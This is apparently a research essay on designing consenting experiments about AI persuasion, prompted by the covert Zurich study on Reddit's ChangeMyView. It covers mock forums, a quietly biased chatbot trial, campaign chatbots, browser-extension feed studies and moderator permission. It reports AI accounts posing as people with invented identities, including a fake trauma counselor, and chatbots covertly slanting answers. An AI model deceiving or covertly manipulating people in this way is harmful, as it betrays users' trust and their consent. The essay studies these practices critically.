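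### Asking the Zurich question with volunteers

Researchers could combine these pieces into a version of the Zurich experiment in which everyone has agreed to take part. They would open a private forum for a few weeks and invite regular ChangeMyView members and people from a survey panel. Researchers have recruited regular members openly before. For *Thread With Caution* (2022), they found volunteers to test a discussion tool through a pinned announcement on ChangeMyView and direct messages. They checked people's past activity to screen out fake accounts and paid participants with gift cards. On average, participants had been active on ChangeMyView for three years.

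The experiment could run as follows:

1. The consent form says that some replies may come from an AI, that personal details in them may be invented, and that the researchers will reveal everything at the end.
2. Each participant posts a view they actually hold, on any subject including current news, and privately rates it from 0 to 100.
3. Software randomly assigns the thread to receive an AI reply, a reply from a skilled human writer, or neither. The other members can comment on all the threads.
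4. AI and human replies arrive after similar delays. Some AI replies draw on a profile of the poster, and only for posters who have allowed this.
5. Posters award deltas in public, as on the real forum. They also rate their view again in private, once when the thread closes and once a month later.

This design would supply the control group that the covert test lacked, and the private ratings would show what a delta means. Suppose 200 posters get an AI reply, and the researchers count a move of at least 10 points toward it as a change of mind:

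| | Moved 10 points or more | Moved less |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded a delta | 24 | 12 |
| Awarded no delta | 30 | 134 |

The delta rate is 18%, the same as for the Zurich team's personalized replies. But a third of the deltas went to replies that hardly changed the poster's rating, and 30 people changed their minds without awarding a delta. The threads without a study reply would show how many posters change their ratings that much anyway.

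The sample would not have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two delta rates *p* and *q* at the usual significance level, the required number is

*threads per condition = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

If AI replies succeeded 17% of the time and human ones 3%, as the Zurich team reported, 70 threads per condition would be enough to detect the difference. With the pessimistic estimate of 8% for the AI, it would take about 320. If the human writers did better than ordinary commenters, as they should, the number would rise. Detecting a difference between 18% for personalized replies and 17% for generic ones would take more than 22,000 threads per condition, so neither a volunteer forum nor the covert test could detect it by counting deltas.

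Reply timing would be harder to copy. In the Thanksgiving forum, students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who got a later reply had typically left. The Zurich accounts never replied within ten minutes. A single 15-minute session would end before many of the replies arrived, so posters would need a notification and a reason to come back.

### How close a mock forum comes to a real one

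Participants tend to find mock platforms moderately realistic. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025), they rated the platform 4.47 out of 7 for realism and 4.69 for similarity to real social media, only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Even a platform that looks realistic can lack what makes people careful or stubborn on a real one.

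The students in the Thanksgiving forum had no established reputations, because the software had just invented their names. A ChangeMyView regular has a username with a history, and conceding a point in front of people who know that name may be embarrassing or may earn respect. The students risked little by conceding, which could make them easier to persuade, and they also had little to gain from arguing well.

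Another is the audience. Lisa Oswald, who led a study of political discussion, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* that small laboratory groups "wouldn't have captured the public character of social media." Her team instead created six private subreddits with up to 100 members each. According to *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, 520 Americans discussed 20 political issues there over four weeks and answered weekly surveys. The study examined why some people post constantly and others never do, and it had no AI accounts. But it shows that paid, consenting people can sustain a discussion on Reddit itself for a month, in groups large enough for most members to be spectators. A month is also long enough for members to acquire a reputation.

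Payment affects who takes part and what they do. In the main Spark Social study, 2,218 people completed the task, and another 3,580 accepted a place and then gave it up. Some of those who left were probably ineligible, and others may not have wanted to install an app, but those who remained were willing to try an unknown social network for $7.50. They also had to stay for 15 minutes, whereas real users close a thread when it bores them.

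These weaknesses mostly come from limits on time, money and recruitment. A month-long forum for established ChangeMyView members would reproduce most of the setting and much of the right population, but its members would know they were in a study. Hoes and colleagues acknowledge that their own platform has this limit, and note that subtle cues may also reveal that an account is AI.

### Forums without people

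Because AI accounts can easily fill a forum, researchers might want to leave people out altogether. Some simulations contain up to a million AI agents. These simulations have no human participants to deceive or harm, and running another version takes only computing time.

But the result depends on how the simulated users change their minds, which the designers have to assume. The DartPost bots trained on simulated accounts whose opinions were a running average of what they had seen. A rule of this kind is

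*new opinion = (1 − a) × old opinion + a × opinion in the post*

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *a* is 0.1, an account starts at 0 and it sees ten posts that all express an opinion of 1. It ends at 0.65. Repetition always works on such an account, because the formula makes it work. Real people get bored, argue back or block the author. A simulation like this can be useful for training software, but it can't reveal whether repetition persuades people.

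When language models play the users, their reactions are still assumptions, and they are harder to inspect than an explicit formula. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared such reactions with those of real people. Human participants stated a position, read three messages from peers and stated their position again. The researchers then gave a language model each person's background, personality and starting position, along with the same messages, and had it answer in their place. The models were poor at reproducing how people changed their views, much like the AI judges tested on archived ChangeMyView threads.

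AI users also write differently from real ones. Chakraborty and colleagues had AI agents continue 120 real Reddit threads and scored the comments on how similar they were in meaning. Human comments scored 0.23, those from ordinary agents 0.54 and those from agents with personas 0.46. The AI comments were also more cheerful and much less toxic. An argument that persuades AI users may therefore fail with real people, or the reverse.

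*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies how one AI agent changes the beliefs of others and how the change spreads. This is a reasonable subject in itself, because AI systems increasingly exchange arguments. But the number of agents an argument converts is not an estimate of the number of people it would convert. Researchers would still have to run the experiment on people to find out how well one predicts the other.

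Simulated users are more useful for testing an experiment beforehand than for replacing it. A trial run can expose software faults and show how quickly the AI accounts reply. It can also show what the accounts claim about themselves, so researchers can catch false identities, such as an invented trauma counselor, before participants see them.

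## Consenting participants in everyday use

People on a mock forum know that researchers sent them there to read and post. Researchers can instead recruit people openly, give them a tool they would use anyway, such as a chatbot or a social media feed, and alter it for some of them. These participants know they are in a study, but nobody tells them to sit through an argument, and on many days they may not come across one. Paid conversations are least realistic in how people are exposed to arguments, and these studies address that weakness.

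### Eight weeks with a quietly biased chatbot

The clearest example is the eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, who recorded their plan before collecting the data. Of the 3,160 participants, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. A control group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

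The quiet arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, those shifts would be about 1 point and 11 points.

In the third group, the open conversation had about the same effect as chatbots have in ordinary survey experiments. The quiet chatbot's small effect therefore cannot be explained by unusually stubborn participants, a policy on which people won't change their minds, or questions that fail to detect a change of mind.

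Measured in standard deviations, the open conversation was about 11 times as effective as eight weeks of quiet argument. On the yes-or-no policy question it was about 21 times as effective (21 percentage points against 1). The ratio in standard deviations is safer to quote, because a figure that rounds to 1 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, so the true ratio on the policy question could be 14 or 40.

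The smaller effect may also be indistinguishable from zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's answers before and after correlated at 0.8, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about ±0.05 standard deviations. The true effect of the quiet arguments could then be anything from slightly negative to about 0.085. Even 0.085 would be less than a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

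### Why the quiet arguments did so little

The average of 0.034 covers everyone who had the quiet chatbot, including anyone who never brought up the policy. People ask chatbots about recipes, homework and emails, and many could easily go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. Someone who never mentions it hears no arguments, so presumably their opinion does not move because of them. In that case

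*effect on people who met the arguments = average effect ÷ share of people who met them*

| Share who raised the policy at least once | Implied effect on those people (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If only a tenth of the group ever raised the policy, the quiet arguments persuaded those people about as much as the open conversation persuaded the third group. If everyone raised it, the arguments were weak. The effect on public opinion is the same in both cases, but the AI is much more persuasive in the first.

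Researchers who run the chatbot can use its logs to find out which case is closer to the truth. They have to compare people in the treatment group who raised the policy with people in the control group who also raised it, because people who discuss economic policy with a chatbot probably differ from those who don't.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, while the quiet arguments could have come at any point during them. Changes of opinion fade, so a survey at the end would catch more of the open conversation's effect than of most quiet arguments' effects. If the quiet arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks and people kept 40% of each shift after a month, as in some of the follow-up studies, about half of the total shift from those arguments would have faded by the end. Without that fading, the quiet effect would have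 been about 0.07 standard deviations, and the gap would be fivefold instead of elevenfold. Fading alone therefore can't account for the difference, but fading and the fact that only one person in five raised the topic could together account for all of it.

Openness about the chatbot's aim probably did not help the third group. In the UK experiment that varied disclosure, telling people a chatbot's aim halved its effect. Hiding its aim should therefore have given the quiet chatbot an advantage, but it still did much worse.

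### What this means for the realism argument

The Zurich team argued for secrecy because informed participants do not respond to persuasion as people do in real life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla used recruited participants to reproduce a realistic threat, a chatbot that slants its answers on one policy. They did not have to conceal the study to keep the slant hidden. A consent form for such an experiment could explain that researchers run the chatbot, record the conversations and may alter some of its answers, without naming the policy. This is incomplete disclosure, but participants can still leave.

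This design exposed people to persuasion more realistically than the covert test did. Original posters on ChangeMyView have asked for arguments, so they are more like people in the openly persuasive conversation than people going about their day. If the gap in the eight-week experiment came mainly from exposure, then keeping participants unaware of the experiment matters much less than realistic exposure, which the covert test lacked.

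That conclusion has limits. Everyone in the eight-week experiment knew they were a participant, so it can't measure the effect of being observed. People might also avoid discussing politics with a researchers' chatbot, in which case the experiment would underestimate how often they discuss it with an ordinary one. And a chatbot that someone has chosen to use differs from a stranger's comment on a forum, so a weak effect in one is only a rough guide to the effect of the other.

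Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That reasoning is sound for a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot, but less reassuring about a company whose chatbot people already use. If 50 million users shifted by a real 1 percentage point, 500,000 people would change their answer, which is enough to matter in a close election. The company could also program its chatbot to raise the subject unprompted, which the experiment did not test.

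### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as a process with two steps. A person has to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied this to chatbots in 2025 and argued that nearly all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance, because experiments deliver the message to everyone. For a whole population, the two steps multiply:

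*impact = share of people reached × average effect on the people reached*

Suppose, based on the numbers from the eight-week experiment, that an operator can either slant a chatbot's answers for all its users, which moves opinion by 1 percentage point, or invite the users to an openly persuasive conversation, which moves those who accept by 21 points. If 2% accept, the invitation moves opinion across all users by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points, less than the slanted answers do. The invitation has the larger overall effect only if more than 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, of users accept.

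An experiment that assigns exposure averages over people who would have welcomed the conversation and people who would never have started it, so its result may differ from the "average effect on the people reached." If the people who accept the invitation mostly agree with the operator already, few are left to persuade, and the effect might shrink from 21 points to 8. If they are curious and undecided, it could be larger than 21. Zaller also argued that the two steps work in opposite directions, since people who follow politics closely receive more political messages but are better equipped to resist them.

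Chen, Kalla and colleagues used the two steps to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In a second survey experiment, 5,267 people considered in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, restroom access for transgender people, or an argument against raising the federal minimum wage. Each person watched a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or saw something unrelated. Pooled across the three issues, the advertisements and the chatbot were equally good at winning support, though the advertisements did slightly better on the five-point scale. Any advantage for the chatbot would therefore have to come from reaching people at lower cost.

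The relevant figure for a campaign is

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one voter to receive the message ÷ share of receivers who are persuaded*

If it costs $8 to get one voter to talk to the chatbot, and the conversation persuades 13 in every 100, each persuaded voter costs about $62. Using real-world costs, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The comparison depends heavily on the cost of getting voters to talk to the chatbot. At $16 per conversation, the same chatbot would cost $123 per persuaded voter, more than traditional methods. They also warned that traditional methods are much easier to scale up. A campaign may be able to recruit the first thousand people for its chatbot cheaply but be unable to recruit a million at any price.

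Newer models have improved the second step. When Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison in 2026 with seven frontier models, the chatbots beat the advertisements. If a conversation now persuades 20 people in 100 instead of 13, the $62 in the example falls to $40. More persuasive models still have no effect on people who never open the chat.

### How many people choose to talk

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried chatbots that text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes them as a way to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

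Of 100,000 voters who got such a text, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would keep talking for an hour. If every reply led to a conversation as persuasive as the ones in the surveys (13 percentage points), the campaign would win over about 220 people, or 0.22% of those texted. If only the hour-long conversations were that persuasive, it would win over 22 to 44.

This figure comes from one campaign, and not every text was meant to change a mind. The people who reply are also an unusual group, likely to include loyal supporters and people who want to tell the campaign to go away. Still, the figure comes from actual use and is far below the 4.8% at which an open conversation would match eight weeks of slanted answers.

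People's stated willingness to take part is less informative. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey on imagined campaign contacts, persuasive intent lowered willingness by 0.23 in the UK and 0.18 in the United States. Only the British drop was statistically significant, but the American one narrowly missed, so the data don't show a real difference between the countries. Persuasive contact had a much larger effect on people's sense that their freedom was threatened, raising it by 0.87 in the United States and 0.79 in the UK. Someone who feels that way may say in a survey that they would take part and still delete the actual text.

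Researchers could measure reach and acceptance together with consenting participants. They would recruit a panel for a general study of AI tools, then offer an optional, unpaid conversation about a political subject. The share who take up the offer is an estimate of reach. Software would then randomly assign half of those people to the persuasive chatbot and half to a neutral one, which measures the effect on people who chose to talk. If 4% of 10,000 people took up the offer, there would be 400 conversations. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and a before-and-after correlation of 0.8, the margin of error for the effect would be about ±3.5 points, small enough to detect a typical chatbot effect. Uptake would probably still be higher among panel members than among the public, because people join panels to take part in things.

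### The search for effects in the real world

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in everyday life as it is in studies, the effects would be visible by now, and they are not. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If AI messaging had caused a late swing toward Republicans, the polls should have underestimated them, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

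His explanation is the one the eight-week experiment points to. People in studies volunteer their attention and are willing to read long, dense messages, which he calls "easy-mode persuasion", whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Participants also tend to trust the AI, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly.

Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon accepts the experimental results but argues that being persuasive is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

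The midterms are good evidence against a huge effect from AI persuasion but no evidence against a modest one. If an advertisement made with AI works about as well as one made by a film crew, replacing one with the other doesn't change the result. Polls in October would already include voters persuaded in September and would miss only the latest changes. Most importantly, the effects predicted from reach are too small to see in an election. To detect a difference of 0.22 percentage points between two groups of voters in a randomized experiment, researchers would need about 810,000 people in each group. An election has no control group, and a polling error of four points would hide an effect of that size.

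Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports the view that attention is the obstacle. But the report covers only the operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful operation has more reason to stay hidden and may be better able to. Similarly, Tadepalli remarks that bot accounts on Twitter do not seem to be changing anyone's mind, but people would have trouble noticing if they were.

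Some of the measured effects are on actions, not just survey answers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that consenting participants signed real petitions after talking to a chatbot, and participants in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave real money to charity. These results count against the criticism that people only move sliders, but they don't answer Tadepalli's main point, because these participants had also agreed to have the conversation. Simon's claim that settled views are hard to shift fits the experiments less well, since the largest shifts in the UK chat experiments came from people who initially disagreed, though they too had agreed to listen.

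The Zurich experiment's accounts earned 137 deltas from real users of a website, which counts against the view that AI persuasion doesn't happen outside the lab. The result still fits the explanation about attention quite well, because the bots did not need to win anyone's attention there.

### Whether dishonest persuasion needs a covert test

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, draws a different lesson from the Zurich study. Writing for the research organization Forethought, Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and deception, and by that definition places current AI systems somewhere between the average person and the average professional. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. But the Zurich study seems to Linch "*much more* ecologically valid" because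 it was unethical, since the AI persuasion worth fearing will also use unethical tactics, such as inventing a trauma counselor.

This argument for covert testing is better than the Zurich team's own because it concerns what the AI may do and not just what the audience knows, but it doesn't establish that the test has to be covert. Researchers can let an AI lie to people who have agreed to it, for example in a mock forum with invented identities. Some lies are too harmful for any ethics committee to approve, such as posing as someone's friend for months to isolate them from their family. But a committee that refuses this for volunteers would be unlikely to allow it for people who never volunteered, so covert university research can't test such lies either.

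Linch also compares GPT-4o's 78th percentile in OpenAI's offline test with the 98th percentile of the live Zurich replies. The two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them shows nothing about how much realism adds, although Linch takes it as a sign that offline tests understate what the models can do.

Tadepalli excludes the influence of an AI that controls a platform and selects what its users see. Such a system doesn't have to attract people's attention, because they are already scrolling. Testing it requires access to people's real feeds.

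### Changing a volunteer's feed with a browser extension

Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe the large commercial social networks as closed to outside researchers, who normally can't change the systems, can't observe who saw what, and don't know how the rankings work or which experiments the companies are already running. Some companies have collaborated with selected academics, but this is rare.

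Researchers can change what volunteers see without the company's help by using a browser extension, a small program that volunteers install and that alters web pages on their own computers after the site has sent them. Volunteers log in to their usual accounts and see their usual contacts, but the extension can move posts up or down, hide some, add a label or insert something new. Nobody else's feed changes. Researchers used the same technique to show participants an invented Reddit thread in a single session, but here the extension runs in the background for weeks.

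An experiment on AI persuasion could work like this:

1. Volunteers rate their views on ten subjects, consent to changes in their feed that the researchers will explain at the end, and install the extension.
2. Software randomly picks some of the ten subjects for each person. The extension inserts AI-written posts on those subjects and leaves the others alone.
3. The extension records which inserted posts reached the screen and for how long.
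4. After a month, volunteers rate all ten subjects again.

Each person then serves partly as their own comparison, because they got AI posts on some topics and not on others. The records also let researchers separate whether people read the posts from whether the posts persuaded them, which the Zurich team could not do. Suppose the extension inserts 60 posts on a topic in a month, and the volunteer scrolls past 45 in under a second and reads 15. If the volunteer's opinion hardly changes, the researchers can tell whether the posts failed to persuade or just went unread.

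A volunteer might reply to an inserted post, and no one would receive the reply. They might also mention the post to a friend who can't find it, or act on a false claim in it before the study ends. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by showing only real posts and changing their order, but then they depend on what other people have written.

Only the volunteer sees an inserted post, so they also have no audience for it and see no one else argue with it. The method keeps exposure natural but loses this part of the social setting. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that interventions on live platforms capture real behavior but can be limited in scale and in how far the findings generalize, and may raise legal and ethical concerns. Extensions, for instance, mainly work in desktop browsers, while many people use social media through phone apps. A person willing to let researchers read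 and rewrite their feed for a month is probably more trusting than most, which could make them easier to persuade.

### Experiments on open platforms

Some newer networks make the workaround unnecessary. They separate the protocol, the shared rules for identities and exchanging posts, from the apps people use to read and write posts. Bluesky runs on one such protocol, the AT Protocol, and Mastodon runs on another. Because the parts are separate, outsiders can replace the app or the moderation service as well as the feed. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rated this approach highly on both realism and consent. They report that researchers have already tested alternative feeds during major political events, as well as a modified app intended to reduce emotional manipulation.

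A custom feed selects and orders posts that already exist on the network. It is suited to testing, for example, whether people change their minds when they see more arguments from the other side, or whether a feed could tilt opinion without containing any false posts. Participants can switch back to their old feed whenever they like, and the point at which they do so shows how much steering they will put up with.

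A custom feed is less suited to testing AI-written arguments because the AI's posts would have to exist on the network, where people outside the study could read them, reply to them and be persuaded. If the accounts posed as human, those people would be in the same position as the users of ChangeMyView. A modified app can avoid this by showing the AI's posts only to participants. A browser extension can do the same, but a modified app gives researchers control of the whole program and works on phones as well as computers.

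Open networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon have their own selection problem. Their users have already left the most popular platforms, or at least looked beyond them, and only some will accept a researcher's feed. A study of those who do may still correctly show how a feed changes opinion, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect on voters at large.

Even when every participant has consented, an experiment on a real network can also affect people who haven't. A volunteer who reads an AI's argument in a modified app and finds it convincing might repeat it to 300 followers. Those followers never agreed to take part, and neither did the people whose posts the app moved down the feed. Their exposure is slight and similar to what happens on any network every day, unlike receiving a personal reply from a false identity. But volunteers can consent only for themselves, and the other members of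 a community also have an interest in an experiment that takes place inside it.

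## Permission from online communities and their moderators

An experiment inside a forum raises the question of who can speak for its other members. Samia Hurst applied to the moderators a rule that requires the agreement of a community's authority. She told Horizons that the rule originally concerned rural communities. She compares a subreddit to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they arrive.

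Hurst did not ask for each poster to be warned in advance. The team could have obtained the community's consent through its moderators and still kept individual posters unaware, so the need to keep people unaware of a test does not justify failing to ask the moderators.

### Who agrees when a community agrees

| Form of permission | Who agrees | Who has not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator approval | The volunteers who run the forum | Its members |
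| Public notice with a way to opt out | Nobody explicitly, though members can refuse | People who never saw the notice |
| Vote | The majority of those who voted | The minority, and everyone who did not vote |
| Joint design | Moderators, who also help choose the question and the method | Its members |

The subreddit r/schizophrenia has tried all of these except joint design. Its rules require moderators' approval for any research. In June 2024, a British team published a study of posts there without asking the moderators, and retracted it that December after complaints. The moderators then polled members, who chose to keep the rule. The moderators also offered a tag that members could display next to their username to opt out of data collection. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025), nobody used the tag, so the moderators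 removed it.

When nobody uses an opt-out, it is hard to know why. Members may have been content with the rule, not noticed the tag, or not wanted to display it. Silence would be even weaker evidence of agreement on a forum with nearly four million subscribers, most of whom probably never read announcements.

The schizophrenia study only collected posts. An experiment that sends people AI arguments involves them more, and moderators are in a worse position to agree to it on their behalf. Moderators control who may post, which bots may run and who sees the record of removed comments, but they can't give a particular poster's consent to having a stranger try to change their mind.

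Members also dispute how far moderators speak for them. During a protest in 2015, moderators shut down many subreddits to pressure Reddit. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) reports that some communities censured or ejected moderators who had joined without consulting them. In other communities, members used votes to push reluctant moderators into joining. On ChangeMyView, the moderators waited almost six weeks before telling members about the Zurich experiment, to give the university time to respond, and some members asked whether the moderators should have told them sooner.

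A vote by members has more authority, but it seems to require revealing the experiment. A commenter on Retraction Watch, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that members could vote on whether to allow deceptive posts for research in general, just as citizens can accept that war plans stay secret without seeing any particular plan. The commenter expected most members to vote no, but thought the researchers could have tried.

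### Experiments that moderators helped to design

The most developed model of community permission comes from J. Nathan Matias, who built software called CivilServant during his doctorate so that online communities could run experiments on their own policies. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025) explains the procedure:

1. Moderators and researchers settle on something to test, such as a message pinned to the top of a discussion.
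2. The moderators give a bot account whatever permissions they choose. Under the terms in CivilServant's *Reddit Mods*, they can end the experiment at any time.
3. The software checks the forum at regular intervals, archives what it finds, and randomly assigns each new discussion to the treatment or control group.
4. The bot pins the message in the treatment discussions.
5. The researchers analyze the archive and report back to the community.

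The largest published example took place on r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators. The moderators removed roughly half of all comments by newcomers for breaking the rules, and they wanted to know whether posting the rules would help or scare people off. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias 2016, updated when the journal PNAS published the study in 2019) covers 2,190 discussions over 29 days. Some of them, chosen at random, opened with a welcome message that listed the kinds of comment moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators.

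According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules when no message stating them was posted. Posting the message raised this by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. Moderators therefore have more comments to remove, even though a larger share comply. For example, if a set of discussions would normally attract 1,000 newcomer comments, moderators would accept 525 and remove 475. With the rules posted, it would attract about 1,700, of which they would accept about 1,035 and remove 665.

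An average can also hide opposite effects within one forum. In the first analysis of the experiment, Matias (2016) found that the message increased newcomer comments by 59% in ordinary discussions but cut them by 65.5% in question-and-answer sessions with scientists. A covert test of only one type of thread would have missed this difference.

Permission allowed better measurements than outsiders could have made. The outcome depended on moderators' decisions to remove comments, and knowing which discussions had the message might have made them stricter or more lenient there, so they changed the forum's code to hide the message from themselves. The software also recorded comments before moderators removed them, whereas the Zurich team lost more than half of its threads. But the software recorded only people who commented, so Matias could not tell whether the message changed how people behaved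 or changed who joined in. Permission to use a forum's records does not cover surveying its readers.

The moderators of r/worldnews, which had 14 million subscribers, raised the question themselves. They wanted to cast doubt on unreliable stories but feared that the extra comments would lead Reddit's ranking system to promote those stories. Joho the Blog's *[liveblog] Nathan Matias on The Social impact of real-time algorithm decisions* (2017) describes the resulting three-month experiment. Some discussions had a pinned message asking readers to check the facts, some had a message that also asked them to vote the story down if they couldn't verify it, and others had neither.

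Nieman Lab (2017) reports that both messages roughly tripled the rate of comments with links in discussions of tabloid stories. Stories with the fact-checking message got about half the score of stories with no message, so the moderators' fear, though reasonable, was wrong for at least that message. When the message also asked for downvotes, Matias found no significant effect on the score.

### What the members of r/science knew

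The moderators of r/science and an ethics board at MIT reviewed the plan in advance, and Matias debriefed the community afterward. He mentions no earlier announcement in his account, so for commenters the study was a covert field test, although they could all read the message. It had the unaware participants and real setting that the Zurich team wanted, and the moderators had helped design it.

The difference is in what the researchers did to people. The message was true and came with the moderators' authority. Moderators post rules all the time, so they were agreeing to something they could have done anyway. Having an AI pose as a trauma counselor is well outside their powers. Moderator approval is a good basis for testing how a forum runs itself, but a much weaker one for testing how easily a stranger with a false identity can influence its members.

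CivilServant's later terms for moderators are also more open than the r/science procedure, since they require both sides to keep the research transparent to the subreddit throughout. Matias and Mou (2018), in a paper also called *CivilServant*, studied what happened when two communities discussed their results publicly. The evidence influenced moderators' practices and community policies. Communities and platforms later replicated the experiments. Members of ChangeMyView got nothing comparable from the covert study, since they had no part in choosing the question.

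Researchers who work with moderators do not need the kind of partnership that platform companies offer to a few academics, but they are still bound by the platform's rules.

### What ChangeMyView's moderators allow

The moderators of ChangeMyView cooperate with some researchers. One moderator, u/DuhChappers, told Retraction Watch that the team was "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The Zurich team had not asked, and the moderator said it was "actively manipulating members", which crossed a line they could not accept.

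The CMV Mod Team went further in its public statement, describing the forum as a "decidedly human space" whose members do not come to discuss their views with AI. It considered even a well-designed study unethical if researchers carried it out this way. It was concerned about harm to the community as well as to individuals.

Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, developed this point in an interview for Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*. The researchers had reasoned that comments like theirs appear online every day and were unlikely to traumatize any one reader. MacGregor thinks research ethics also has to consider the effect on the group, because a thousand individually harmless comments can still damage members' trust that they are talking to people. He was more charitable about the researchers than most of his colleagues were.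 He thought they meant well and praised how openly they answered questions after disclosing the study.

Permission from the moderators would not have been enough. Reddit's chief legal officer said the experiment broke the site's user agreement as well as the subreddit's rules, and u/DuhChappers cited Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation. A team that wants its AI accounts to invent life stories on Reddit also needs the company's permission.

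### What institutions have changed since 2025

After the moderators complained, the ethics commission of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences promised stricter scrutiny, including "coordination with communities prior to experimental studies". A university spokesperson repeated the commitment to Retraction Watch. The moderators had asked for a requirement to get explicit permission, which is stricter because a researcher can coordinate with a community and still go ahead after it says no.

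The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the commission's guidance for applicants, dates from five months after the scandal. It does not require applicants to contact online communities or their moderators. The commission may require this case by case when it reviews applications, but researchers will not learn from the guidance that it is expected.

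The guidance also still allows the group applications that the moderators had criticized. Researchers can register several studies at once for up to four years, including some they have not yet planned in detail. They decide for themselves whether a study needs an application, using the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026). If they later change the plan, they are responsible for checking whether the change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and they have to apply again only if it does. The Zurich team would therefore still judge for itself whether its switch to personalized arguments required a new application.

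When researchers collect data covertly, they must afterwards get participants' express written consent to the use of that data. The guidance gives secret audio and film recordings as examples, but the rule presumably also covers secret experiments on a forum. That would make a repetition much harder, because a team would have to find each original poster, explain what it had done and get written consent. The results would then describe only the posters who agreed, so the covert test would lose one of its few advantages, a sample that includes people who refuse to take part in studies.

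In response, Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. This may deter other covert tests, but it does not clarify whom a researcher with a legitimate question should ask for permission.

Research-ethics bodies seem to have responded mostly with discussion. The Association of Internet Researchers already had guidelines on the difficulty of getting informed consent online and on handling sensitive data. *AoIR Ethics in Action* (Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues, 2025) documents the association's October 2025 panel on applying them. *The Ethics of Consent* (Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer, 2025) discusses the ChangeMyView case in light of an ethics committee that human–computer interaction researchers set up in 2016. That field had already debated field experiments in which bots pose as people, so the Zurich team had precedents. The publisher Springer Nature told Retraction Watch that it judges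 studies of online communities case by case because researchers lack consistently held standards.

### Announcing that some replies will come from AI

A forum that wants to help could permit a partially blinded test of its whole community, in which members know that AI may be present but not which accounts are AI. The moderators would pin a notice saying that some replies during the next three months may come from unlabeled AI accounts run by researchers, who will identify the accounts at the end. Posters could tag a thread to keep the AI out.

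It is unclear whether anyone has done this on an established forum. The Thanksgiving forum comes close, but the researchers had built it and recruited its members. ChangeMyView would probably refuse, given its position on undisclosed AI. In the EU, such a notice might be lawful only under the AI Act's research exemption.

The notice would make members suspicious of every reply, including those written by people. What this does to the results depends on how often readers suspect each kind of reply and how much they discount it when they do:

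*measured success rate = rate without suspicion × (1 − s × c)*

*s* is the share of replies that readers take for AI, and *c* is the share of its persuasive power that a reply loses when they do. The debates with GPT-4 suggest that *s* is about 75% for AI replies and 48% for human ones. Suppose that if readers never suspected AI, AI replies would win deltas 17% of the time and replies by skilled human writers 10% of the time.

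| Power lost when readers suspect AI (*c*) | AI replies | Human replies | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 10.0% | 7.0 |
| One sixth | 14.9% | 9.2% | 5.7 |
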